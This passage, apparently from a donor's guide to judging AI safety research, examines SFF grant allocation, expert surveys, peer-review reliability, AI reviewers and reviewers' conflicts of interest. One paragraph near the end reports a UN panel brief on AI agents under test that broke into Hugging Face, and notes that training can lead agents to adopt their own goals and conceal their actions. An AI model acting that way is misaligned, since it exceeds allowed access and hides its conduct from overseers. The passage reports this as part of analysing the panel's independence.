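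Lantern gets half the money even though Omar thinks it is worthless. If the fund had averaged the two sets of numbers, Lantern would have received $50,000 and Plumbline $150,000. The S-Process favours projects that one person loves over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This may be a good way to find unusual ideas, but it can fund a project that most of the panel considers a mistake. Omar cannot veto Lantern, even if he thinks it is harmful. To stop the grant, he has to persuade Ruth or Tallinn, who could adjust the final amounts in 2025.

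An advantage of taking turns is that the recommenders do not need a common scale. If Ruth doubled all her numbers, her choices would stay the same, because the software only compares her numbers with each other. A generous grader therefore has no more influence than a harsh one, which would not be true if their numbers were simply averaged.

Under these curves, a group can also get more money by asking for more. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar equally for two groups and draws a straight line for each, falling to zero at the most the group can use. If one group can use at most $100,000, its 50,000th dollar will be worth half as much as its first. If the other says it can use $1 million, its 50,000th dollar will still be worth 95 percent as much as its first. The second group will receive far more, even if the recommender is no more impressed by it. Recommenders who notice the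 problem can bend the curves to correct for it.

In the 2025 round, three panels recommended $34.33 million in total, with separate figures for each panel. A small figure does not necessarily mean a low opinion of the applicant. Once one recommender has recommended most of the money an applicant can use, the others have little reason to add more, however much they like it. Principles of Intelligence, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, received $1,002,000 from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track panel and only $12,000 from the six on the Main Track panel. The published table lists amounts without reasons, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Main Track recommenders had a low opinion of it or thought it already had enough money.

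The fund also ran a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's curves. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, which suggests that many recommenders liked FAR AI moderately but few ranked it at the top. The algorithm also increased the totals for groups that agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. About $9.7 million of the total came in this form. Larks would probably have disliked this feature, since he considered matching offers for a particular charity somewhat dishonest, though he admitted to having funded at least one.

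The Survival and Flourishing Fund later published the most useful document for other donors, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and then an extra $15 million to see which groups would get the additional money. The AI Futures Project had received the largest recommendation of the round, about $2 million, but would get only $20,000 of the extra $5 million. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get $780,000. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would get $220,000 of the extra $5 million and nearly $1 million more if the budget grew by another $10 million.

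These numbers are a more direct answer to the question behind Larks's reserves calculation, but they rest on the opinions of twelve people at one moment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders for each round and warns applicants that different people may think differently. A group's recommendation can therefore fall from one year to the next even if its work has not got worse.

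### Other ways to grade

Most small donors will never see a recommender's notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a recommender in 2021 and 2025, offers a partial substitute in a guide to nonprofits that draws on his work for SFF. He gives a short opinion of each group he thinks a donor should consider, and encourages readers to apply their own views about what would help. Like Larks's reviews, the guide presents the opinions of one named judge, but it starts with organisations that want money, whereas Larks started with a year's papers. This makes the guide quicker to use, but it lacks the evidence that let Larks's readers disagree with him paper by paper. It is also more likely to miss groups that never applied to SFF.

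Readers sometimes add information that is missing from the guide. In one exchange, a reader stopped vouching for Orthogonal, a small alignment group, because its members seemed confused about basic mathematics. The reader admitted they hadn't followed the group for over a year, and someone else replied that it had since improved. A donor would want to know about both the criticism and the reply, but might easily have seen only the criticism.

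Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, took a narrower approach in July 2022. He went through about a dozen alignment plans and asked whether each dealt with what he considered the central difficulty. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He concluded that most of the plans did not address this. Each of these conclusions is a published negative verdict on a named approach, though some of the researchers might reply that they never aimed to solve his problem.

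Reasoning based on a single test is much easier to follow than a general impression of quality, but the conclusions depend almost entirely on that test. A reader who expects abilities and good behaviour to spread together will learn little from Soares's critique about which plan to support, and even a reader who agrees with him will not learn which researchers need money. A critic could write a similar review from a different premise, and a donor who read both could at least see where the two reviewers disagreed.

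Surveys avoid relying on one person's judgment. The *Expert Survey* (2025) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected ratings from 53 experts on 105 areas of technical research. The experts rated importance and tractability (how much progress money could buy), and multiplying the two ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25. The highest-scoring area was forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, and six of the top ten involved better tests for dangerous abilities.

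Multiplying importance by tractability can push an important problem down the list. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one that scores 3 and 4 gets 12. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable, some of them in applied security. But the survey defined tractability by what $10 million could achieve in two years, and a large funder may have far more than that. The eight areas near the bottom could interest such a funder more than some near the top, because they may need a bigger budget or more time.

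The score also leaves out how much money an area already receives. If tests for dangerous abilities are as promising as the experts think, other funders may already support them, and the next million might do more good in the area ranked tenth than in the one ranked first. The survey grades topics without naming any groups, which avoids giving offense but leaves donors to find out who does the work well.

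The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, grades AI companies by name, but not safety research. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. The grades cover 37 indicators in six areas, according to TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026), a Spanish article. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

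Letter grades are easy to understand and report. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) could give the ranking and the main complaint, that the industry is failing to deal with existential threats, in a few lines. Such coverage may put pressure on companies, but the grades are little help to someone choosing research to fund. A company could publish the year's best work on interpretability and still score badly because its rules about releasing dangerous models are weak.

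Even for companies, a single letter grade omits a lot. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but Krishan reports that the panel also criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. A customer who cares most about military use might rank Anthropic well below first, but would have to read beyond its C+ to learn of this criticism.

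## Checking whether the grades can be trusted

Suppose a reviewer gives Lantern, the invented lie-detection project, 8 out of 10. A sceptical donor could test reliability, or how far graders agree with each other, by asking a second reviewer to grade Lantern without seeing the first grade. The donor could also test validity, or whether the grades measure what they are meant to measure, by waiting three years to see whether anybody uses Lantern's detectors. Grades can be reliable without being valid, as they would be if every reviewer preferred groups with well-designed websites.

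Larks graded alone, so his reviews cannot show how much another careful reader would have agreed with him. Better evidence comes from machine-learning conferences and research funders, which sometimes have several people judge the same work.

### Two committees for the same paper

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an experiment the two ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers.

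| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers got in only because of which committee reviewed them. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers. The 2021 rate of split decisions is slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees split on 26.6 percent of the remainder.

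The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That is barely better than chance, which is a problem for any field review that names the year's best papers. The committees agreed slightly more about rejections. A paper that one committee rejected had a 15 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 23 percent for a paper chosen at random.

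Some of the disagreements between committees matter less than they seem to. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48 percent of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7 percent did they prefer the other committee's. But in some cases one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A second grader can catch such problems, even if the two graders never agree on matters of taste.

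Cortes and Lawrence tried to find out how much of each 2014 score was taste by splitting it into the part that all of a paper's reviewers shared, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed the harshness or generosity, the other two parts were almost exactly equal. Co-authors know their papers intimately, but they still disagreed about a third of the time when the 2021 chairs asked them to rank the papers they had written together.

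Neither experiment can show which committee was right. The committees came from the same research community, so any prejudice they shared would have looked like agreement. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The 61 percent figure probably understates agreement a little, because the two scores behind each judgment often came from different reviewers, one of whom might mark more harshly.

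### Grant applications

Grading a research group is closer to judging a grant application than a finished paper, since a donor is paying for future work. The best-known study of such judgments, which also has the most discouraging results, is *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). In it, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's own procedure. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. They also did not agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, although they all had the same instructions.

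NIH reviewers normally discuss applications as a panel. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. Each panel had talked itself into a common view, and another panel would have settled on a different one. A team writing a field review could easily do the same in its meetings, and readers would see only a single grade that looked certain. Team members should therefore record their own grades before they talk.

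The 2018 study leaves open whether reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones, because all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, some of them after revision. People who can easily tell a tall person from a short one may still fail to rank a basketball team by height. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found this problem in 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 across all 72 applications, but when they kept only the best ones, their estimates of reliability were low and sometimes exactly zero. The 2018 result is still discouraging for a donor who has already narrowed the choice to four well-regarded safety groups.

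A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), has since found low but clearly positive agreement. It covered 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, and the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Correcting for consistently harsh or generous reviewers would barely help, because they accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Specialists disagreed with each other more than general panel members did, perhaps because they notice more things worth arguing about.

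*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who judge proposals for a European Union research programme, even before they discuss them. This result is hard to compare with those of the other studies because the procedures and statistics differ, but it is a reason not to assume that every grading scheme is as unreliable as the NIH's.

### What more graders buy

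If one grader is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the reliability of a single grader, k is the number of graders, and r_k is the reliability of their average. Reliability here means the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the projects. If r is 0.3, the other 0.7 is noise specific to each grader. Averaging k grades doesn't change the 0.3 but divides the noise by k, because one person's errors tend to cancel another's. So r_k is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

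With r at an illustrative 0.3, three graders reach about 0.56 and seven reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to get there. The NIH might need more still. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 proposals, and estimated that three reviewers reach only 0.2 and that even 0.5 takes 12. (These proposals had also all won funding eventually, which probably lowered the figures.)

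Using several graders adds a lot of work to a field review. Seven graders would need 980 hours in total at the Shallow Review's pace of two hours for each of 70 agendas. Three would need 420 hours and provide much of the benefit, so three is probably sensible for most teams.

The formula works only if the graders' errors are independent. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.3 comes from a taste that all the graders share, say for famous founders, and only 0.2 comes from real quality. Averaging the grades cannot remove the effect of that taste, because all the graders err in the same direction.

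| Graders | Reliability by the formula | Share of variation that is real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

As the team adds graders, the reported reliability in the middle column slowly approaches 1, but the last column never rises above 0.67. A reader who sees only the reported reliability will trust the grades too much.

The NIH scores show signs of something like this. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, and less about the proposal's significance or originality. They suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but is weak evidence of whether the next project is a good idea. Graders in AI safety could easily take similar shortcuts, because many potential graders read the same forums and already know which groups have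 a good reputation.

### AI reviewers as extra graders

Language models look like a cheap way to get seven graders, and some of their reviews are good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, important and backed by enough evidence. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and some from AI. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three tests 60 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a large trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, where survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

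AI reviewers are too similar to each other. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms made by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 3 percent for two humans, even though the three models they used came from different companies. They also identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones, such as exaggerating minor faults and not knowing a subfield's conventions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers often used identical phrases about papers with very different content.

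High agreement among AI graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *APRES* (2026) repeated the NeurIPS experiment with committees of language models, which could be much more consistent than the human committees. But agreement between models from different families varied more and was sometimes worse than chance, which suggests that some of the consistency comes from tendencies that related models share. All of these results come from older, weaker models. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes without becoming less alike. For now, adding one AI reviewer to two or three human reviewers seems better than averaging the grades of ten AI reviewers.

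### Whether high grades predict good results

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citation counts, using a logarithm of the counts so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers had separately marked the papers they thought might have a major impact, and these marks correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence speculate that a clearly written paper makes its reviewers confident and later attracts citations.

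They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for those the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.22. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The claim about poor papers seems generous, because a correlation of 0.22 means the scores account for only about 5 percent of the variation in citations.

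The basketball problem also applies to the accepted papers. They had all passed the same test, so their scores covered a narrow range, and a weak correlation is partly to be expected. Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, especially for safety research. A paper that persuades everybody to abandon a hopeless method may do a lot of good but get few citations, because little further work on the method follows.

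In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched online for each one and sorted the grants by outcome.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
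| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Of the 23 he assessed, 11 (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. That figure could be as high as 74 percent if all six grants with unknown outcomes went well. Those six accounted for more than a third of the money. When Sempere followed up, he found that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so it would have been a mistake to treat a lack of visible results as failure.

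The two assessments Sempere published show how much a grade depends on what is measured. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this as more successful than expected, but noted that the real test is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider change in society. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, relying mostly on the organiser's own account. Sempere kept the other assessments private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, so readers cannot check them.

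The retrospective was valuable as a first attempt, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done one. But it cannot show that the fund chose well, because it did not follow up the applicants the fund had turned down, who might have done just as well, and it compared results with expectations nobody had written down as numbers. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but thought it might be right for a fund that backs long shots. If the fund had said in 2018 that it expected a third of its grants to succeed, readers could have judged whether the results reflected a bold strategy or poor judgment.

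### What a grader should publish

A grader can avoid most of these problems by writing down a little more at the time. For Lantern, the record might look like this:

- **Grade:** 7 out of 10 for rigour. On this scale, 5 means that the detectors worked in Lantern's own tests, and 7 means that they also worked on models Lantern had not used before.
- **Confidence:** Moderate. The reviewer read both papers but did not run the code, and sees a 25 percent chance that a second reviewer would give 5 or less.
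- **Prediction, 5 December 2026:** There is a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 a group with no ties to Lantern will report that the detectors catch at least half the lies in a test Lantern did not design.
- **Plan to revisit:** In January 2029, someone who has not seen the grade will look for such a report, ask Lantern about unpublished work, and publish the answer even if it is "unknown".

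The scale needs to describe evidence, because words like "good" mean different things to different people. The 2021 NeurIPS form defines 7 as "Good paper, accept", which leaves each reviewer to decide what "good" means. Its confidence scale is better, since its levels describe whether the reviewer checked the mathematics and knows the related work. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the organisers would combine in an agreed way. Otherwise, two reviewers who see the same strengths can give different totals because one cares more about originality. Hesselberg and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers worked examples of each level, though they expect only modest gains.

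A single prediction says little about a grader's judgment. If a grader makes 20 predictions at 70 percent, about 14 should come true, but luck alone will often produce anything from 12 to 16. Readers need several years of predictions to tell good judgment from luck. The predictions should also cover some projects with low grades, since a record of only the highly graded ones would have the same gap as Sempere's retrospective.

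Measuring agreement between graders also takes time. Having a second person independently regrade all 70 agendas in a review the size of the Shallow Review would take another 140 hours. If the true reliability were 0.3, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. That would still be enough to identify grades that were nearly random or unusually consistent, and pooling the results over a few annual editions would narrow the range.

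## Dealing with reviewers' conflicts of interest

A reviewer has a conflict of interest if money, employment, friendship or rival research could bias their judgment. This doesn't mean the reviewer is dishonest or wrong. Because the field is so small, almost every qualified reviewer has several such conflicts. If the same donor pays two graders of Lantern, the invented lie-detection project, their agreement about it is less convincing.

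Larks was unusually frank about his conflicts of interest. In earlier years he had been strict about conflicts and had criticised others for being lax. By December 2021 he had many himself, and another ethical obligation stopped him from disclosing them all individually, so he told readers to assume that he could have a conflict over any organisation in the review. The warning was hard to use because it gave readers the same reason to doubt his view of every group, whether he knew its founder well or had never met anyone there.

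### The kinds of tie

Grants are probably the most common source of conflicts of interest. Larks, crediting another forum user, observed that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was so dominant that it was hard to evaluate independently, because virtually everyone able to evaluate it had taken its money or might want to. The hope of a future grant may matter more than a past grant, since a funder cannot easily take back money already spent.

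Many organisations told Larks they would fund the Long-Term Future Fund, but some of them might have been hoping for a grant from it. He decided that most of the answers were sincere, because each organisation could expect only a small share of any extra money the fund received.

Hopes for donations are now much larger. In October, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) that the seven had promised to give away most of their wealth. Half of it would be about $49 billion, though AI safety may get only a small part. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits that are already preparing to expand. A reviewer at one of these nonprofits has a reason to be kind about Anthropic's research, even if they have received no money from anyone there.

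Conflicts of interest from employment are easier to see. Two of the people named to the UN's scientific panel on AI work for companies whose products the panel assesses, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Joelle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

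Lists of affiliations rarely include friendships and family ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed such ties in 2017, when it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Friendship can also affect what a reviewer hears. Larks warned that organisations he knew socially were probably more likely to tell him whom else they would fund.

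A reviewer may also have a rival research agenda. Nate Soares was running MIRI, which had an agenda of its own, when he published his criticisms of other alignment plans. Someone who has spent years on one approach often knows the weaknesses of the others very well, but may be too ready to believe they are fatal.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the men behind two of the field's main funders had large stakes in it. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Dustin Moskovitz, a main donor to Coefficient Giving, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. The newspaper expected his investment to be worth billions. Moskovitz had also attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, was another early investor, and the shares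 made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's Russian-language article *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Chen seems to have been right to suspect that both men had a lot of wealth tied to AI.

These shares could bias a reviewer in either direction. Someone who depends on Moskovitz's money might hesitate to call Anthropic's research poor. But Moskovitz has said publicly that he worries Anthropic and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control, so a harsh review might please him.

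### Ties behind neutral reviews

Reviews that avoid grading have the same ties. Coefficient Giving funded the 2025 Shallow Review, which has a section on Anthropic's safety research. The review discloses this funding in one line near the top. That is enough for readers who already know where Coefficient Giving's money comes from, but a newcomer would not learn that one of Coefficient Giving's donors owned part of a company in the catalogue.

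Researchers whose work the review describes also commented on drafts. This is a good way to catch mistakes, and someone from AE Studio would have quickly spotted the invented titles. But they could also argue for a more flattering summary or against including a critique. A reviewer can keep most of the benefit by asking them to correct only facts, and by disclosing any other changes they request.

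The *International AI Safety Report* has closer ties to a government and to one research group. Bengio and colleagues list nine members of its secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and funds research, and five at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a powerful system, called Scientist AI, that understands the world without acting in it to pursue goals. The report has to discuss technical safeguards, and Bengio, who chairs it, has a strong view on that subject and runs an organisation that works on it.

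*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes the financial connections. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, and the first reason it gave was Bengio's position as chair. There was a practical case for this, because the report needed writers and researchers who answered to Bengio, and Mila could employ them. The government assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment, or at least a summary, a minister replied that the law only required confirmation that the assessment existed.

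In July 2025 the UK government named Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, to the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded his nonprofit, LawZero, up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. The institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers, so companies that the report examines have contributed to a fund that supports his nonprofit.

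The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing individual grants. The UK AI Security Institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed LawZero's proposal, which was one of 60 to succeed out of more than 800. But the government did not answer a question about what interests the advisory board's members had declared, or what rules there were about stepping aside. Even if the advisory board does not choose grants, it may influence which topics the competition favours. Kahl describes these as questions for the institution rather than allegations against Bengio, and nothing in the public record suggests that Bengio acted improperly.

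The *International AI Safety Report* discloses the main facts about affiliation. It lists LawZero and Mila beside Bengio's name, gives the writers' employers, and names 18 companies and other industry groups that commented on drafts, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has no section on contributors' grants, shares or other interests. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first edition, said reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. It gave the chair the final say on scope, writers and wording, but did not say when the chair or anyone else should step aside.

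Bengio has few opportunities to favour LawZero directly, because the report does not rank research groups or recommend policies. As chair, he can still influence what it emphasises. If the report makes loss of control over AI look more urgent, everyone working on that problem may find it easier to raise money, including LawZero's competitors.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has faced more public criticism. The UN's *FAQ* says members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl treats the panel as an example of good practice because officials assessed the candidates' declarations before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on remedies such as recusal (stepping aside from a decision).

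Outsiders cannot check how well this worked. A week after the panel's *Preliminary Report* came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They pointed out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of interest by individual members. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they were concerned that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members.

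The critics disclose ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

The IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy together in a plenary meeting, but governments never settled who should write the rules for the UN's AI panel. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. Ties to states also caused concern, with Ukraine raising a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

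The most serious accusation appeared in the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The UN's standing position, published before the story, is that its disclosure rules help keep the panel impartial. The report and the UN's position could both be true, because an institution that collects declarations should expect to find some conflicts, and finding them is the first step in managing them.

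The panel's work is some evidence against the idea that it was protecting the companies. Four days before the story, it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It added that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A panel trying to please OpenAI's investors would probably have used gentler language.

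The brief does much less to address Tucker and colleagues' concern. Members who have spent years studying loss of control might be too ready to see it in any incident, even if they cared little about OpenAI's share price. In the panel's favour, the brief separates what happened from what might happen later, and does not predict a severe loss of control. Publishing the members' declarations would let readers judge how serious the conflicts were.

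### How much ties distort judgment

The best evidence on how financial ties affect reviews comes from medicine, because drug companies have paid many of the people who review drugs. A 2019 Cochrane review by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues combined ten studies of about 1,000 systematic reviews (reviews that try to find and assess all the research on a question). Reviews with financial ties to drug or device companies were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those without. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the effect could be modest or very large. The reviews with ties also tended to use weaker methods.

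It was unclear whether the ties affected the results as well as the conclusions. An author can report the same numbers as others and still describe them more favorably. Readers of an AI safety review therefore have a reason to trust a tied reviewer's account of what a paper found more than the reviewer's opinion of it. The comparison does not prove that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may seek out researchers who already like their products.

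Ties can also improve a reviewer's judgment. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To separate favouritism from quality, she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the committee but different numbers of close reviewers who were permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She measured quality by the publications and citations the proposed research later produced, including research the agency had turned down.

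Li found that reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, but were also better at telling which of those applicants had good ideas. The second effect was slightly larger. She estimated that excluding close reviewers would reduce the quality of agency-supported research by roughly 2 to 3 percent. Her result covers intellectual closeness, so it doesn't justify using reviewers who own shares in a company or are married to an applicant.

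A simple formula shows why a biased expert can be more useful than a neutral stranger:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average amount by which a reviewer's grades are too high or too low, and variance measures how much they scatter around that average. Suppose a reviewer who knows Lantern's staff grades its work 1 point too high on average, with a variance of 1. Her mean squared error is 1² + 1 = 2. A stranger has no bias, but knows so little about lie detectors that his grades have a variance of 4, so his error is 4 and her grades are more accurate. If her bias grew to 2 points, her error would be 2² + 1 = 5, and the stranger's grades would be slightly more accurate.

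A reader who knew the size of the friend's bias could subtract it and cut her error to 1. This is the usual argument for disclosure, but an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that people are bad at subtracting bias. Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, gave them advice. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

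Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew of it. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues thought disclosure made the advisers feel freer to mislead and encouraged them to exaggerate because they expected the estimators to discount their advice.

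Unlike a student giving anonymous advice about coins, a field reviewer makes some claims that readers can check, and a reviewer who publishes every year has a reputation to lose. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a conflict as dealt with once the reviewer has mentioned it.

### The climate panel's rules

The IPCC has had to manage conflicts of interest among hundreds of authors. In 2010 an external review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, urged it to adopt a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, and governments approved one in November 2011. The council's successor, the InterAcademy Partnership, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that alleged conflicts can undermine a report no matter how competent its panel is.

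The IPCC (2024) now distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias. A person has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's contents. A strongly held view is only a bias, which the IPCC handles by putting people with different views on the same team. Under these rules, Bengio's confidence in Scientist AI would be a bias to balance, whereas LawZero's research grant would probably belong on a disclosure form.

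IPCC authors complete a conflict-of-interest form before they start and report changes every year. They disclose their jobs, research money, investments and patents, who pays for their travel, and whether the report could harm the interests of close colleagues. An author with a conflict can sell the investment that causes it or stay out of the relevant discussions. If neither is possible, the IPCC can keep an author who makes a unique contribution, provided it can manage the conflict and publicly explains its decision. The IPCC otherwise keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

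A field review of AI safety could copy most of these rules, but they cover only current interests and so would miss the field's most common tie. A pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying one day does not. By that standard, a researcher who plans to ask Coefficient Giving for money next spring has nothing to declare. Reviewers should therefore also state on the review's form whether they expect to seek money or work from the group, its main funder or a direct competitor in the next two years.

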